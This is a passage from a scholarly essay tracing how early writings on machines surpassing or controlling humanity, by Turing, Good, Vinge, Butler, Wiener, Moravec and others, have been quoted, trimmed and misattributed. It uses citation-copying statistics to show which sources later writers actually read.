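The other talk is much better documented. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes the series from the BBC's transcripts. Hartree spoke on 5 May, Newman on 8 May and Turing on 15 May, and the engineers Freddie Williams and Maurice Wilkes followed in June. The BBC repeated Turing's talk on 3 July. Typists made the transcripts from disc recordings of all five speakers, whom they sometimes misunderstood, and none of the recordings survives. Turing's own script is at King's (AMT/B/5; *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) gives the full reference), so readers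 can compare it with the transcript.

The Third Programme was the BBC's intellectual service, and a 1949 estimate put its audience for a single broadcast at about 90,000. Hartree told these listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Newman compared a machine obeying instructions to a train obeying the points on a railway, but warned that even the programmer of a fairly short program may be unable to predict what it will do. Turing said that a machine can do only what we order it to do, but that we need not know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be". This helps explain why he thought that switching off the power might be needed.

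Turing's thousand-year time scale applied only to the danger that machines might supersede us. He thought that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine whose typed answers were very hard to tell from a person's. After discussing the danger, he said that people customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by naming something human that no machine could imitate, but that he could offer none.

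Turing's words had already changed in the only review of the series that Jones found, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly magazine, *The Listener*. Armstrong complained that he had wanted to interrupt every few minutes to ask what Turing meant. Turing had said that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Armstrong attributed the question to people who dislike the whole idea: "If machines could think," they say, "where would we be?" His version leaves out the possibility that machines might think more intelligently than people.

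In her memoir, Sara Turing calls her son's talk the second in the series, but it was the third. She names the other speakers as Newman, Williams and Wilkes, and her count is wrong because she leaves out Hartree. Copeland's introduction to Turing's *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) includes Hartree among the speakers but still calls the talk the second. Copeland probably took the number from the memoir, since he takes an anecdote from it in the same paragraph.

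### How writers mix up the two talks

The two talks are easy to mix up because both concern machines that surpass us and writers usually date both to 1951. They also appear one after the other in *The Essential Turing*, with "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" just before the Third Programme talk. Turing had already used the title "Intelligent Machinery" for a report he wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, so a reference to "Turing, *Intelligent Machinery*" could mean either text.

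A writer may mistakenly look for the remark in Turing's *Mind* paper because its bibliography includes *Erewhon*. The paper discusses the fear of thinking machines only as an objection that Turing dismisses, the "heads in the sand" view that the consequences would be too dreadful and so we should hope that machines cannot think. He does not say in it that machines will take control. Muehlhauser and the textbook both avoid this mistake, but someone who copied the textbook's label "Turing (1996)" without the explanation that Turing spoke in 1951 could misdate the remark.

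Writers combine Turing's two talks more often when they interpret him than when they quote him. In the Third Programme talk, Turing speaks of a "new danger" that machines might supersede us. In the heretical talk he expects machines to take control, but he uses the word "danger" only once, about mathematicians making mistakes. A writer who says that Turing warned of the danger of machines taking control has therefore combined the warning in the first talk with the prediction in the second. Wilks, in his Gresham lecture, cites only "Turing's (1951) warning", which could refer to either talk.

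The philosopher Diane Proudfoot discusses Turing's jokes about the fear of AI in "Mocking AI Panic", a 2015 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a passage that other scholars have quoted, she describes Turing as following Butler, whom he cites in the heretical talk, and then quotes from the Third Programme talk. She keeps the words of the two talks separate, but she writes that if runaway AI comes, Turing said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Proudfoot applies this remark to machines that escape control, whereas Turing made it about machines that people manage to keep subservient.

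### Where quotations start and stop

Turing's sentence begins "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and its last ten words refer to Butler's *Erewhon* for how this would happen. Muehlhauser's timeline quotes it only up to "control", so readers have no reason to think that anything is missing.

The cut removes Turing's reference to Butler, his only explanation of how machines would come to rule. The sentences before it give reasons to expect clever machines, but don't explain how they would govern anyone. Butler's machines rule through people's dependence on them and need no revolt. Without the reference, "take control" sounds much more like a seizure of power.

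The cut also hides where Turing got the idea. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and she thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Readers who see the reference may at least wonder how seriously Turing meant a prediction he took from a satire.

A quotation that starts at "therefore" drops "At some stage", Turing's only indication of when machines would take control. Earlier he says that once machine thinking had started it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expects machines to outstrip us quickly, but leaves open how much later they would take control. Muehlhauser's summary describes a possibly rapid move from machine intelligence to machine control, which applies the speed to both, although "possibly" allows for doubt.

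Other quotations start earlier, at "It seems probable". The LessWrong post on the textbook's fourth edition does this, misprinting "probable" as "probably". In Turing's text, those words follow "for" and explain why intellectuals would still have plenty to do. Starting at "It" makes part of a teasing reassurance look like a separate forecast. It also omits "for the sake of argument", the condition Turing set for the whole passage.

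The notes on Fermat's Library paraphrase Turing inaccurately, even with his full text beside them. They credit him with predicting that machines will have a survival instinct, apparently because he said there would be "no question of the machines dying". He meant that machines, unlike people, would not die. He said nothing about their wanting to live, which later writers such as Russell discuss as a separate problem. The notes also present his remark that machines could converse with each other as a prediction of the internet. They shorten his last sentence to "machines will take control", which leaves out the words "at some stage", the condition and the reference to Butler.

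Even a complete quotation may mislead modern readers, because Turing uses "should" after "we" where most people now would use "would". "We should have to expect the machines to take control" states what would follow if such machines existed, and "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" describes how people would feel. Readers may easily take the first as advice to prepare and the second as advice to be modest.

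## What copied errors show about who read the originals

Copeland and Turing's mother give the same wrong number for the Third Programme talk, which suggests that Copeland took it from her memoir. If both had given the right number, nobody could tell whether he had used the memoir, the BBC's transcripts or some other record. Accurate copies of an original match even if neither writer has seen the other's work, so correct text that two writers share doesn't show who read what.

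Some shared mistakes are weak evidence of copying. The person who misspelt Wiener as "Weiner" on LessWrong may not have copied the spelling, because many people make that mistake on their own. An indicative error has to be one that two writers would be unlikely to make separately and that the next writer copies without noticing.

### Counting misprints

In *Read before you cite!*, circulated in December 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in citations to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite. Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had 4300 citations. They found misprints in 196 of these, but only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number occurred 78 times.

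Their reasoning is that anyone who repeats somebody else's misprint has copied the reference. Somebody must have made each of the 45 misprints for the first time, which leaves 151 people who copied. They presume the other 45 innocent. If D is the number of distinct misprints and T the total, the share of citers who consulted the original, R, is roughly

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

This is an upper limit, because some of the 45 may have made their misprints while copying from a reference list. To get from the 196 misprints to all 4300 citers, Simkin and Roychowdhury also need a model of how references spread. They suppose that each new citer finds the reference in some paper that already cites the original. With probability R he reads the original, and otherwise he copies the reference as he found it, including any misprint. Either way, he has a small chance of adding a misprint of his own. After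 many citations, the proportion of misprinted references settles down, and the model gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

where N is the number of citations. For the 1973 paper this comes to 0.22, almost the same as the simple ratio, because misprints are rare. But the proportion takes a long time to settle, since the first citation was presumably correct. Allowing for this brings the estimate down to 0.17. The abstract gives about 20 per cent.

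The simple ratio D/T can mislead when few people read the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury show that it then approaches 1/ln N, which is about 0.12 for a paper with 4300 citations. A ratio of 0.12 for such a paper would therefore mean that hardly anybody had read it, not that 12 per cent had. Comparing the ratios of different papers would also make the most cited ones look less read than they are.

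### What the count assumes

Simkin and Roychowdhury overstate how unlikely it is that two people make the same misprint by chance. A four-digit page number can have one wrong digit in only 36 ways, nine for each digit, not the 10,000 they give. Some of the repeated misprints may be coincidences. Their main result still holds, because 196 random slips of this kind would produce each wrong number about five times, and one misprint appeared 78 times.

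They also define a "reader" generously, as anyone who consulted a trusted source, such as the original or a well-kept database, when compiling the references. This includes people who checked a database without opening the paper, but excludes people who knew the paper well and copied the reference from another article.

Simkin and Roychowdhury think that few people both read a paper and copied its reference. Before the internet, they say, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. This is a fair answer for people who found the paper that way, but not for a physicist who had read it years earlier and only needed the page number, or one who reused the reference list from his own last article. A few authors who reused their lists could add many copies of one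 misprint to the count.

Specialists in citation statistics discussed the paper on a mailing list that month. Stegmann (2002), in a post also titled *Read before you cite!*, thought the conclusion might well be true but some of the equations probably needed changing. Burrell, a statistical modeller, replied that analysts should explain outliers rather than dismiss them. The misprint that occurred 78 times needs such an explanation. If it began in an article that everybody in the field used, it is better evidence of that article's influence than of physicists' general habits.

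Earlier studies gave very different figures. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss a study by Broadus of 148 papers that cited both a famous book and an article whose title the book had got wrong. Only 34 of them, or 23 per cent, repeated the error. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they "surmise" that many of the others had copied both references from a third source. This could be right, but it only explains why evidence of copying is missing, and some of the others may have looked up the article.

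Hoerman and Nowicke studied a case much closer to the history of the quotations about AI. Cole and Cole had introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage by Ortega. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, and concluded that six had copied it. The sample is small, and because all seven papers cited Cole and Cole, copying was more likely among them than among papers that quote Ortega in general.

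Online databases have not stopped authors from copying citations. *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a post on the Groningen blog Mindwise, describes a wrong citation that 21 other papers repeated exactly.

Too few people have misquoted Good's paragraph for anyone to calculate R for it this way, but a single mistake can still show where a quotation came from.

### "Any any man however clever"

In the symposium text of his 1993 essay, Vinge quotes Good's definition of a machine that surpasses "any any man however clever", but Good wrote "any" only once. The repetition is easy to miss in the text file on Vinge's university website because the first "any" ends a line and the second begins the next. The printed text in the NASA proceedings breaks the line at the same place, so it probably comes from the same file.

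People who reproduce the whole essay usually keep the extra "any", and other small differences show which version they used. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, is a print-out of a revised online text, with "any any" in the middle of a line, where it is easier to see. It shares some wording with the symposium text, such as the remark about Good's machine "with a dose of caution", and some with the magazine version, such as the prisoner "locked in your home", who was "confined to your house" in the symposium text. It therefore looks like an intermediate version, and may be close to the revised copy that Vinge sent to Brand.

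Whoever revised this text also corrected the quotation from *Dune* but missed the obvious slip in another quotation. The forbidden machine in the *Dune* quotation is now "in the likeness of the human mind".

The magazine text has a single "any", so somebody, perhaps an editor, removed the extra one late in the process. Vinge's 2013 reprint follows the magazine text and also has a single "any". The copy of Vinge's essay on the website of Kurzweil's writings has the doubled word but, like the revised text, omits "still" from the remark that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", so it probably comes from the revised text. The Decoder's copy has both the doubled word and "still", so it comes from the symposium text.

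The doubled "any" would be a useful clue if it appeared in a text that quoted Good without the rest of Vinge's essay. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Barrat's extract on Gizmodo and the quotation page at organism.earth all have a single "any". Four web searches for the doubled phrase found it only in copies of Vinge's essay, but the search engine does not match exact phrases, so it could have missed other examples.

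A correct quotation is weak evidence that a writer read the original. Bostrom's earlier paper, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), quotes Good's paragraph with a single "any", then quotes Vinge's prediction that the human era will end. That prediction comes from the abstract of Vinge's essay, which is in the symposium and revised texts but not the magazine text. So unless Bostrom took the prediction from someone else, he had probably seen a version of the essay with the doubled "any". He may have copied Good's words from that version and corrected them, or he may have taken them from the monograph.

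The five correct quotations are probably only weak evidence that the writers used the monograph. By a rough calculation, if all five had used a text with "any any", and writers or their editors remove such a slip nine times out of ten, the chance that all five quotations would be correct is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. They would certainly be correct if all five writers had used the monograph, so the evidence favours the monograph by less than two to one. If people removed the slip only half the time, the chance would be about 3 per cent, and the five quotations would be strong evidence against Vinge's online text as the source. The higher rate seems more realistic for a published article, because doubled words are easy to correct once somebody notices them.

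The higher rate may be an overestimate for pasted quotations. MIRI, for example, left the extra "be" in the extract it took from Muehlhauser's post. None of this applies to writers who used the magazine text, which had no error to copy.

### The sentence about the twentieth century

Vinge quotes Good with a subtler change. After the docility proviso and a line of dots, he adds the sentence about the twentieth century from Good's conclusions, but leaves out the reason at its end, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'".

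The missing reason matters little, because the explosion appears in the paragraph above. Joining the two statements matters more, because it makes Good appear to say that the machine will be the last invention if it is docile, and immediately afterwards that it will be the last invention, without any condition. The statements are dozens of pages apart in the monograph. The dots between them are not visible in the scanned proceedings, though the scan may have lost them.

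This joined quotation is a much better clue than the doubled word. It reads smoothly, so nobody would correct it without checking the monograph and finding that the second sentence has lost its ending. Two writers are also very unlikely to independently pick the same distant sentence and cut it at the same word. Even Vinge kept the shortened ending when he revised the quotation in 2003.

Vinge's 1993 quotation joins words from the second section of Good's monograph to words from its conclusions, so he had probably seen at least those parts of the original. He may instead have copied the joined quotation from an earlier writer, but no earlier example has turned up. If he read only the beginning and the end, that would explain why he missed Good's proposal for teams of people and computers at chess.

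Web searches found the join only in versions of Vinge's essay, but they did not cover Wikipedia or collections of research preprints, where other examples could easily be. This is some evidence that later writers did not generally take the whole quotation from Vinge. The searches cannot show whether writers took only the first paragraph from him, because their quotations would not include the join. Most short quotations of Good end at "need ever make", well before the join.

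That shared stopping point is weak evidence of a shared source. Yudkowsky's report, Bostrom's 2005 article, MIRI's FAQ and organism.earth all put a full stop there, but the phrase makes a natural ending, and anyone looking for a memorable line might stop at the same place. Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, so his report and the FAQ may well share a source, though the full stop alone would not show it.

### Words that a copy could not supply

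The words that writers include are stronger evidence. Someone who copies Good from Vinge can lose or change words, but cannot add Good's next sentence without another source. Vinge's essay lacks the sentence about the survival of man and the two sentences about science fiction that end Good's famous paragraph. Barrat, Toon and organism.earth quote the survival sentence, so none of them can have relied on Vinge alone. Russell quotes one of the science fiction sentences in *Human Compatible*, and the blogger at flyingpenguin quotes both, along with Good's bracketed references.

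This shows that they used a fuller source than Vinge's essay, but not that they opened the monograph. Later writers could take the words from Barrat's or Russell's book, as the Roanoke College course page does from Barrat's. The bracketed references are better evidence, because most writers remove them and someone who prints them probably had the original or a copy of it.

The text at organism.earth spells "ultra-intelligent" with a hyphen in the sentence about survival but "ultraintelligent" in the next paragraph. Printers often split a long word with a hyphen at the end of a line, and a person or program copying the page can mistake that hyphen for part of the spelling. If that happened here, the sentence was first copied from a printed page or a scan, though it may have passed through several other copies since.

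### Wiener's sentence

The same test helps with Wiener. Bostrom's endnote in *Superintelligence* includes Wiener's point about the machine's speed, so Bostrom cannot have taken the sentence from a version that replaces that point with an ellipsis, as the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook does. He must have used the article in *Science* or a source that quoted it more fully.

The textbook changes Wiener's "efficiently interfere" to "interfere effectively". The new wording reads as naturally as Vinge's join, so a copyist would have no reason to correct it. But two writers could more easily make this change independently, because a writer today would normally say "effectively" in that sentence, and someone quoting from memory could do the same without having seen the textbook. The new wording and the ellipsis together are much stronger evidence of copying than either is alone,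 because a second writer working independently would have to alter the phrase and also cut the sentence at the same point.

Even then, the textbook may not be the source, because Russell has written about AI risk in several places and could have reused his version of the sentence in any of them. The fourth edition came out in 2020, so anyone who used the altered wording earlier must have found it elsewhere or made the same change independently.

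## Hopeful and satirical texts presented as warnings

Later writers usually present the early texts on machines as warnings, but even an exact quotation can mislead readers if the writer quoting it mistakes its purpose. Wiener's 1960 article is a warning. He describes a harm, assumes that nobody wants it, and tells readers what to make sure of. Turing, Butler and Moravec are harder to classify, because Turing may have been teasing, Butler was a satirist, and Moravec favoured the machines.

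An author who gives a full warning claims that something dangerous may happen, judges that it would be bad, and advises people to act. The advice can be implied, as when someone shouts that the ice is thin. Without the judgement, the author has only made a forecast. Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark on a singularity is a forecast, since Ulam doesn't say whether the end of human affairs as we know them would be bad.

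### Whom Turing was teasing

Before predicting that machines would take control, Turing jokes about the people who would object. He says that building such machines would meet great opposition "unless we have advanced greatly in religious toleration from the days of Galileo". This compares the builders to Galileo and their opponents to the Church that condemned him, which is an odd choice for anyone who wanted to discourage people from building the machines.

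Gonçalves traces the joke back to a quarrel at the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing designed a computer after the war. In November 1946, after newspapers had begun to write about an "electronic brain", the laboratory's director, a grandson of Charles Darwin, told *The Times* that the new machines "will in no way replace thought". But the following February, Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the computer would have masters, who planned its instructions, and servants, who fed it with cards, and that it would in time take over both jobs. He thought the masters might try to keep the machines out of their own work by surrounding it with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", and he called this "a very real danger".

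Turing returned to these people in his 1948 report for the laboratory, which lists objections to intelligent machines. One is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He says it is as common among intellectual people as among others, because "they have more to lose". He calls the objection purely emotional and says it doesn't really need refuting.

Gonçalves therefore thinks Turing wanted to see a particular class humbled, not the whole human race. He also finds a utopia behind the satire. Turing imagined machines that learned as children do, each taught by its own owner, and joked that proud owners would repeat the funny thing their machine had said that morning. Gonçalves argues that such machines, taught by individuals rather than states or large companies, would spread power more evenly.

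The 1947 lecture is good evidence about whom Turing was teasing. The evidence for the utopia is thinner, since in the '51 Society talk the machines take control, and Turing doesn't say that ordinary people would gain anything. In the *Mind* paper he describes the abilities he expects machines to have as "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". Gonçalves takes this to mean that Turing thought his project realistic but was hopeful about it. That is fair, but being hopeful about what machines will be able to do is different from having a plan for society.

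In "Mocking AI Panic", Proudfoot also thinks that Turing was joking, but she writes that he "poked fun at the fear of out-of-control AI". She adds that his "gentle mockery" had a serious edge because he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race. Gonçalves replies that she does not ask why he would welcome it, or whether he was really aiming at everybody. Gonçalves's reading fits the '51 Society talk better, because Turing names the intellectuals there, while Proudfoot's fits the Third Programme talk, where he says "we" and the humiliation of being overtaken by a pig or a rat would apply to everyone.

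Others have thought the passages hardly need interpreting. In 2004 Copeland called Turing's vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff" and "now hackneyed". By contrast, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 2007 that "Turing was his own Mary Shelley", meaning that Turing had foreseen the dark side of his own invention. Readers who take the prediction literally, as Muehlhauser did in his timeline, are closer to McDermott's view.

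There is good evidence that Turing was serious about at least part of it. He said much the same thing every year from 1947 to 1951, to mathematicians, civil servants, newspaper readers and radio listeners. In early 1952, facing prosecution for homosexual acts, he wrote to a friend that he feared people would use his sexuality to discredit his belief that machines think. He would have had less reason to worry if the belief had been a joke. His colleague Denis Williams recalled that "with him jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

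Turing was probably sincere in this talk when he predicted that machines would surpass people. He teases intellectuals that they will have plenty to do in keeping up with the machines, and the joke works only if the machines really will outstrip them, which is a reason to think he believed they would. It is much less clear how literally he meant the sentence about machines taking control, because the joke works without it and he leaves the details to a satirical novel.

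Even if Turing's forecast was wholly sincere, the talk is not a warning, because he never says in it that control by machines would be bad. He comes closer in the Third Programme talk, where he speaks of a "danger" that can give us anxiety. But the only thing he hopes there that people will not put great effort into is giving machines human features unconnected with intelligence, such as the shape of the body. He thought the results would be unpleasant, like artificial flowers, and he put attempts to build a thinking machine "in a different category".

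At the time, the warnings came from Turing's opponents. On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a lecture in London that the idea of thinking like machines lent itself to political dogmas "inimical to man's happiness". Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect, and that a sonnet written by a machine "will be better appreciated by another machine". The *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably did not mean this to be taken too seriously.

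Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, did take it seriously. In a letter to *The Times* on 14 June he urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He also mentioned Butler's Erewhonians, who had guarded themselves against the possible hostility of machines. The letter thus used Butler against Turing sixteen months before Turing listed *Erewhon* in the *Mind* paper. Turing did not need the letter to remind him of the novel. But he probably read it, since it was about him, and if so, he may have been cheerfully accepting Trethowan's reproachful comparison when he ended his talk with *Erewhon*.

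### What Butler wrote after "war to the death"

The end of Butler's 1863 letter to The Press changes the meaning of its call to destroy every machine, which otherwise looks like the plainest advice in any of these texts. After "no quarter shown", he tells readers to go back at once to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he writes, the objection "at once proves that the mischief is already done", because people have raised a race of beings that they cannot destroy, and people are "absolutely acquiescent" in their own bondage.

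Butler sets up his argument so that he cannot lose it. If people are able to destroy the machines, they should, and if they are not, they are already slaves. A reader who objects that nobody can live without ploughs and ships only gives him more proof of slavery. Butler's readers could not have given up every machine, so the practical message is that it is too late. He then offers the subject "gratis" to the members of the Philosophical Society and promises to work on it himself "at some future and indefinite period", which suggests that he did not think the matter urgent.

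In a 2012 timeline, lukeprog ends the quotation from Butler's letter at "no quarter shown", with an ellipsis, under a heading that says Butler recommended giving up machine technology. The cut removes the joke and the part of the letter that has aged best, a single sentence in which Butler raises the idea that people might come to depend on machines so gradually that they could not turn back. Kaczynski, Joy and Russell all later worried about this kind of dependence.

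An earlier ellipsis in the same extract omits a much longer passage, from "the inferior race" to the prediction that machines will hold supremacy, including nearly everything Butler says about life under them. He describes the machines as serene creatures without jealousy, avarice or sin, and lists the human miseries they will be spared, some taken word for word from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. He writes that people will be "probably better off" as the machines' domestic animals than in their wild state. Butler, who was farming sheep when he wrote this, adds that the human use of meat has increased the happiness of animals far more than it has reduced it.

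The timeline also cuts the end of the prediction, where Butler writes that machine supremacy is something "no person of a truly philosophic mind can for a moment question". He writes this in the voice of a pompous amateur who has just apologised for knowing too little about natural history or machinery. The timeline marks every cut with an ellipsis, but readers cannot tell from these that several hundred words of comedy are missing.

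Reprints have changed the letter's tone as well. The online transcription of The Press's 1935 reprint lacks the passage about creating our own successors, though a computer produced the transcription and may have skipped lines. It also has "We shall refrain from asking ourselves" where the collected edition of Butler's early essays has "We shall find it impossible to refrain", which reverses the meaning. In the reprint, people are "constantly" rather than "probably" better off under the machines, and the computer is unlikely to have misread one of those adverbs as the other. Both versions include the full ending.

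In a quotation that circulates online under the title of Butler's 1863 letter, the machines rule us "with a rod of iron". That phrase is not in the letter, where he writes of the machines' "beneficent rule". It probably comes from an enlarged version he wrote for the London journal *The Reasoner* in 1865, which he mentions in the *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon* (Standard Ebooks). Quoting it as part of the letter makes Butler sound harsher in 1863 than he was.

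In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, Samuel Butler calls the theory that machines will supplant people "obviously absurd". He says he first developed the idea "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning", then put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His intended target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. Samuel Butler hid this aim partly because *Erewhon* was already "as heavily weighted with heterodoxy as it would bear". In the published *Preface to Second Edition* (Standard Ebooks), he offers the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" but leaves readers to guess which book he had in mind.

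By Butler's own account, the most famous early warning about machines is an example of bad reasoning, meant to teach readers to distrust the method. But he was not an impartial witness. Reviewers had read the chapters as an attack on Darwin, whom he admired, and he was anxious to correct them. He was also explaining in 1872 something he had written in 1863. Parts of the preface are joking, too. When a correspondent pointed out that he had misquoted the Latin grammar, Butler replied that design, ignorance and a slip of the pen must each have contributed to the mistake.

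Butler's other writings on machines suggest that he found the idea more interesting than he told Darwin, though not more frightening. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, describes his article of July 1865, in which machines are extensions of the human body and do people good. "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship," he writes there. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he used machines to ask whether living things are only complicated mechanisms, a question he took seriously for years. He decided that it made more sense to find mind in all matter than to find it nowhere. He seems to have dropped the letter's call for war on every machine, since *Erewhon* has only a milder version of it.

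### Moravec's reason to hurry

Moravec presents the opposite difficulty, because he states the danger sincerely and more bluntly than Turing or Butler. The extract from *Mind Children* (1988) in lukeprog's timeline begins "...intelligent machines... threaten our existence..." and adds that machines merely as clever as people will have enormous advantages in competition. Moravec then asks why anybody should rush headlong into an era of such machines, and answers that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable".

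The extract keeps this answer, and the heading above it says that we may need to hurry towards AI despite the threat, so the timeline represents his conclusion fairly. A search did not find the text of the printed pages, 100 and 101, to compare with the extract. One ellipsis may have removed a qualifying phrase, since it falls where a writer would naturally put one, between the subject, "intelligent machines", and the verb, "threaten". The next person to shorten the extract could easily stop at "threaten our existence" and make an advocate look like an alarmist using only his own words.

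Moravec argues that we should hurry because the universe is "one random event after another". Sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand. A bigger and more competent culture can cope with bigger disasters, and bigger disasters are rarer. So a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever", by which he means a chance greater than zero.

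The mathematics is sound. If a culture faces a steady 1 per cent risk of destruction every century, its chance of lasting a thousand centuries is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about one in 23,000, and the chance goes on shrinking towards nothing. Now suppose that growth cuts the risk to 1/4 in the first century, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving all of them is

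(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

The risk has to fall quickly for this to work. If the risk per century falls only from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the chance of lasting 99 centuries is one in a hundred, and the chance of lasting longer keeps shrinking towards zero. This is why Moravec insists on rapid growth.

The argument is weaker as a reason to build intelligent machines soon. The sun will not expand for billions of years, so there is no need to rush on its account, and medicine and telescopes are better first responses to the virus and the asteroid than superhuman minds. Moravec also counts the machines only as protection. If building them carries a risk of its own, that risk belongs in the first term of the product, and a large enough risk would cancel the benefit of all the later terms.

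But Moravec would not count the replacement of people as the same kind of disaster, because he wants "our culture" to survive. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he writes that "what awaits is not oblivion" but a future he calls "postbiological". The human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and machines will pass the culture from one generation to the next without human bodies or genes. At the end of the book he says that he has argued for nudging evolution towards better vision, and he looks forward to "new worlds". He hopes that machines will carry on after mankind has gone, unlike Good, whose monograph opens with the hope that the machine will save mankind.

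He had held this view for over a decade. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) calls intelligent machines the final step in a revolution in the nature of life. He complains that computers of the time are between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing, and thinks engineers could close the gap in ten years. The essay is a plea for more computing power, which he repeats in the 1988 chapter with a grander justification.

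*Mind Children* appalled many readers. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that it was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay on it. These judgements are a reasonable response to what Moravec predicts, but they are the readers' own, as is Joy's description of a later Moravec scenario as a textbook dystopia. Writers can accurately cite Moravec as admitting a danger, but those who say he warned of it attribute Weizenbaum's opinion to him.

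The table applies the three tests to the passages that later writers quote.

| Passage | Does the author claim a danger? | Does he judge the outcome bad? | Does he advise people to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, '51 Society talk | He predicts that machines will take control but does not call it a danger | No | No |
| Butler, 1863 letter | Yes, slavery to machines | He calls it both "beneficent" and "bondage" | Yes, by destroying every machine, but he then suggests that it is too late |
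| Moravec, *Mind Children* | Yes, to human existence | No, because the culture survives | No, he advises going ahead |

Of the three texts, Butler's letter reads most like a warning, but Butler said that he did not mean it. Moravec's passage is probably the most useful to someone arguing that AI is dangerous, provided that they make clear he wanted it built. People who fear a technology may exaggerate its power, but an enthusiast has little reason to say that it threatens our existence unless he believes it.

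## Early thinkers the standard lineage leaves out

Between Butler's letter and the 1970s, other people wrote about machines that would rule or replace mankind, but books on AI risk rarely quote them. They include George Eliot, Karel Čapek, Dominique Dubarle, C. M. Cade, Hannes Alfvén and Julius Lukasiewicz. These six had different languages, professions and kinds of writing, so any single explanation for their neglect would have to fit very different cases.

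### Eliot and Čapek

*Shadows of the Coming Race* comes near the end of the novelist George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and throws out the light ones, and he wonders whether "steely organisms" will one day supersede us. His cheerful friend Trost, whose name is German for consolation, answers that machines are slaves that need our care: "When we cease, they cease." The narrator isn't so sure. If machines need less and less tending, he argues, they may come to feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and natural selection would then drive people out.

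He imagines successors that would make speeches and hold discussions in silence, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Good's "zombie world" of 1970 is much the same.

Eliot doesn't ask readers to believe any of it. When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, the narrator says that they are flying about in the air like germs and that "Nobody really holds them." In *Artificial Intelligence: George Eliot, Ernst Kapp, and the Projections of Character* (2020), the literary scholar Helen Small reads the chapter as a parody of how people speculated about the future, in which neither man reasons well. The coin-weighing machine had been at the Bank since 1851, and the narrator leaps from this one narrow skill to a machine that can find true premises. Small points out that the historian Aaron Benanav finds the same leap in recent writing on automation. She thinks Eliot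 foresaw the debate about machines better than the machines themselves.

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* was published in Czech in 1920 and first staged in 1921. Its robots are manufactured workers who rise up and kill their masters. In an English version, a robot defends the killing by saying, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings," and tells his listener to read history. Butler's machines win because they are useful and Good's because they are intelligent, while Čapek's robots have learned cruelty from humans.

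### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle (1907–1987) was a French Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic and later a dean of philosophy in Paris, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. He reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after it came out. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the very first reactions in the general press and attributes its speed to the book's joint publication by a Paris publisher and MIT.

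The anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprints Dubarle's whole article in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle thinks that the new calculating machines probably matter more than the atomic bomb. He asks whether a state could build one to collect information on production, markets and opinion, work out how people would react to each possible policy, and pick the best. He treats politics as a game in von Neumann's mathematical sense, and thinks a state with such a machine would always be the shrewdest player. Without using force, it could leave everybody else to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

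He doubts that this will happen soon, because the rules of the human game are incomplete and change as the players react to the results. His example is the 1948 American election, in which the Gallup poll wrongly predicted that Truman would lose. He thinks predictions would become stable only if most people were unaware enough for better-informed players to exploit them, or were willing to leave decisions to a few leaders. His worst case is a world state built on deliberate injustice.

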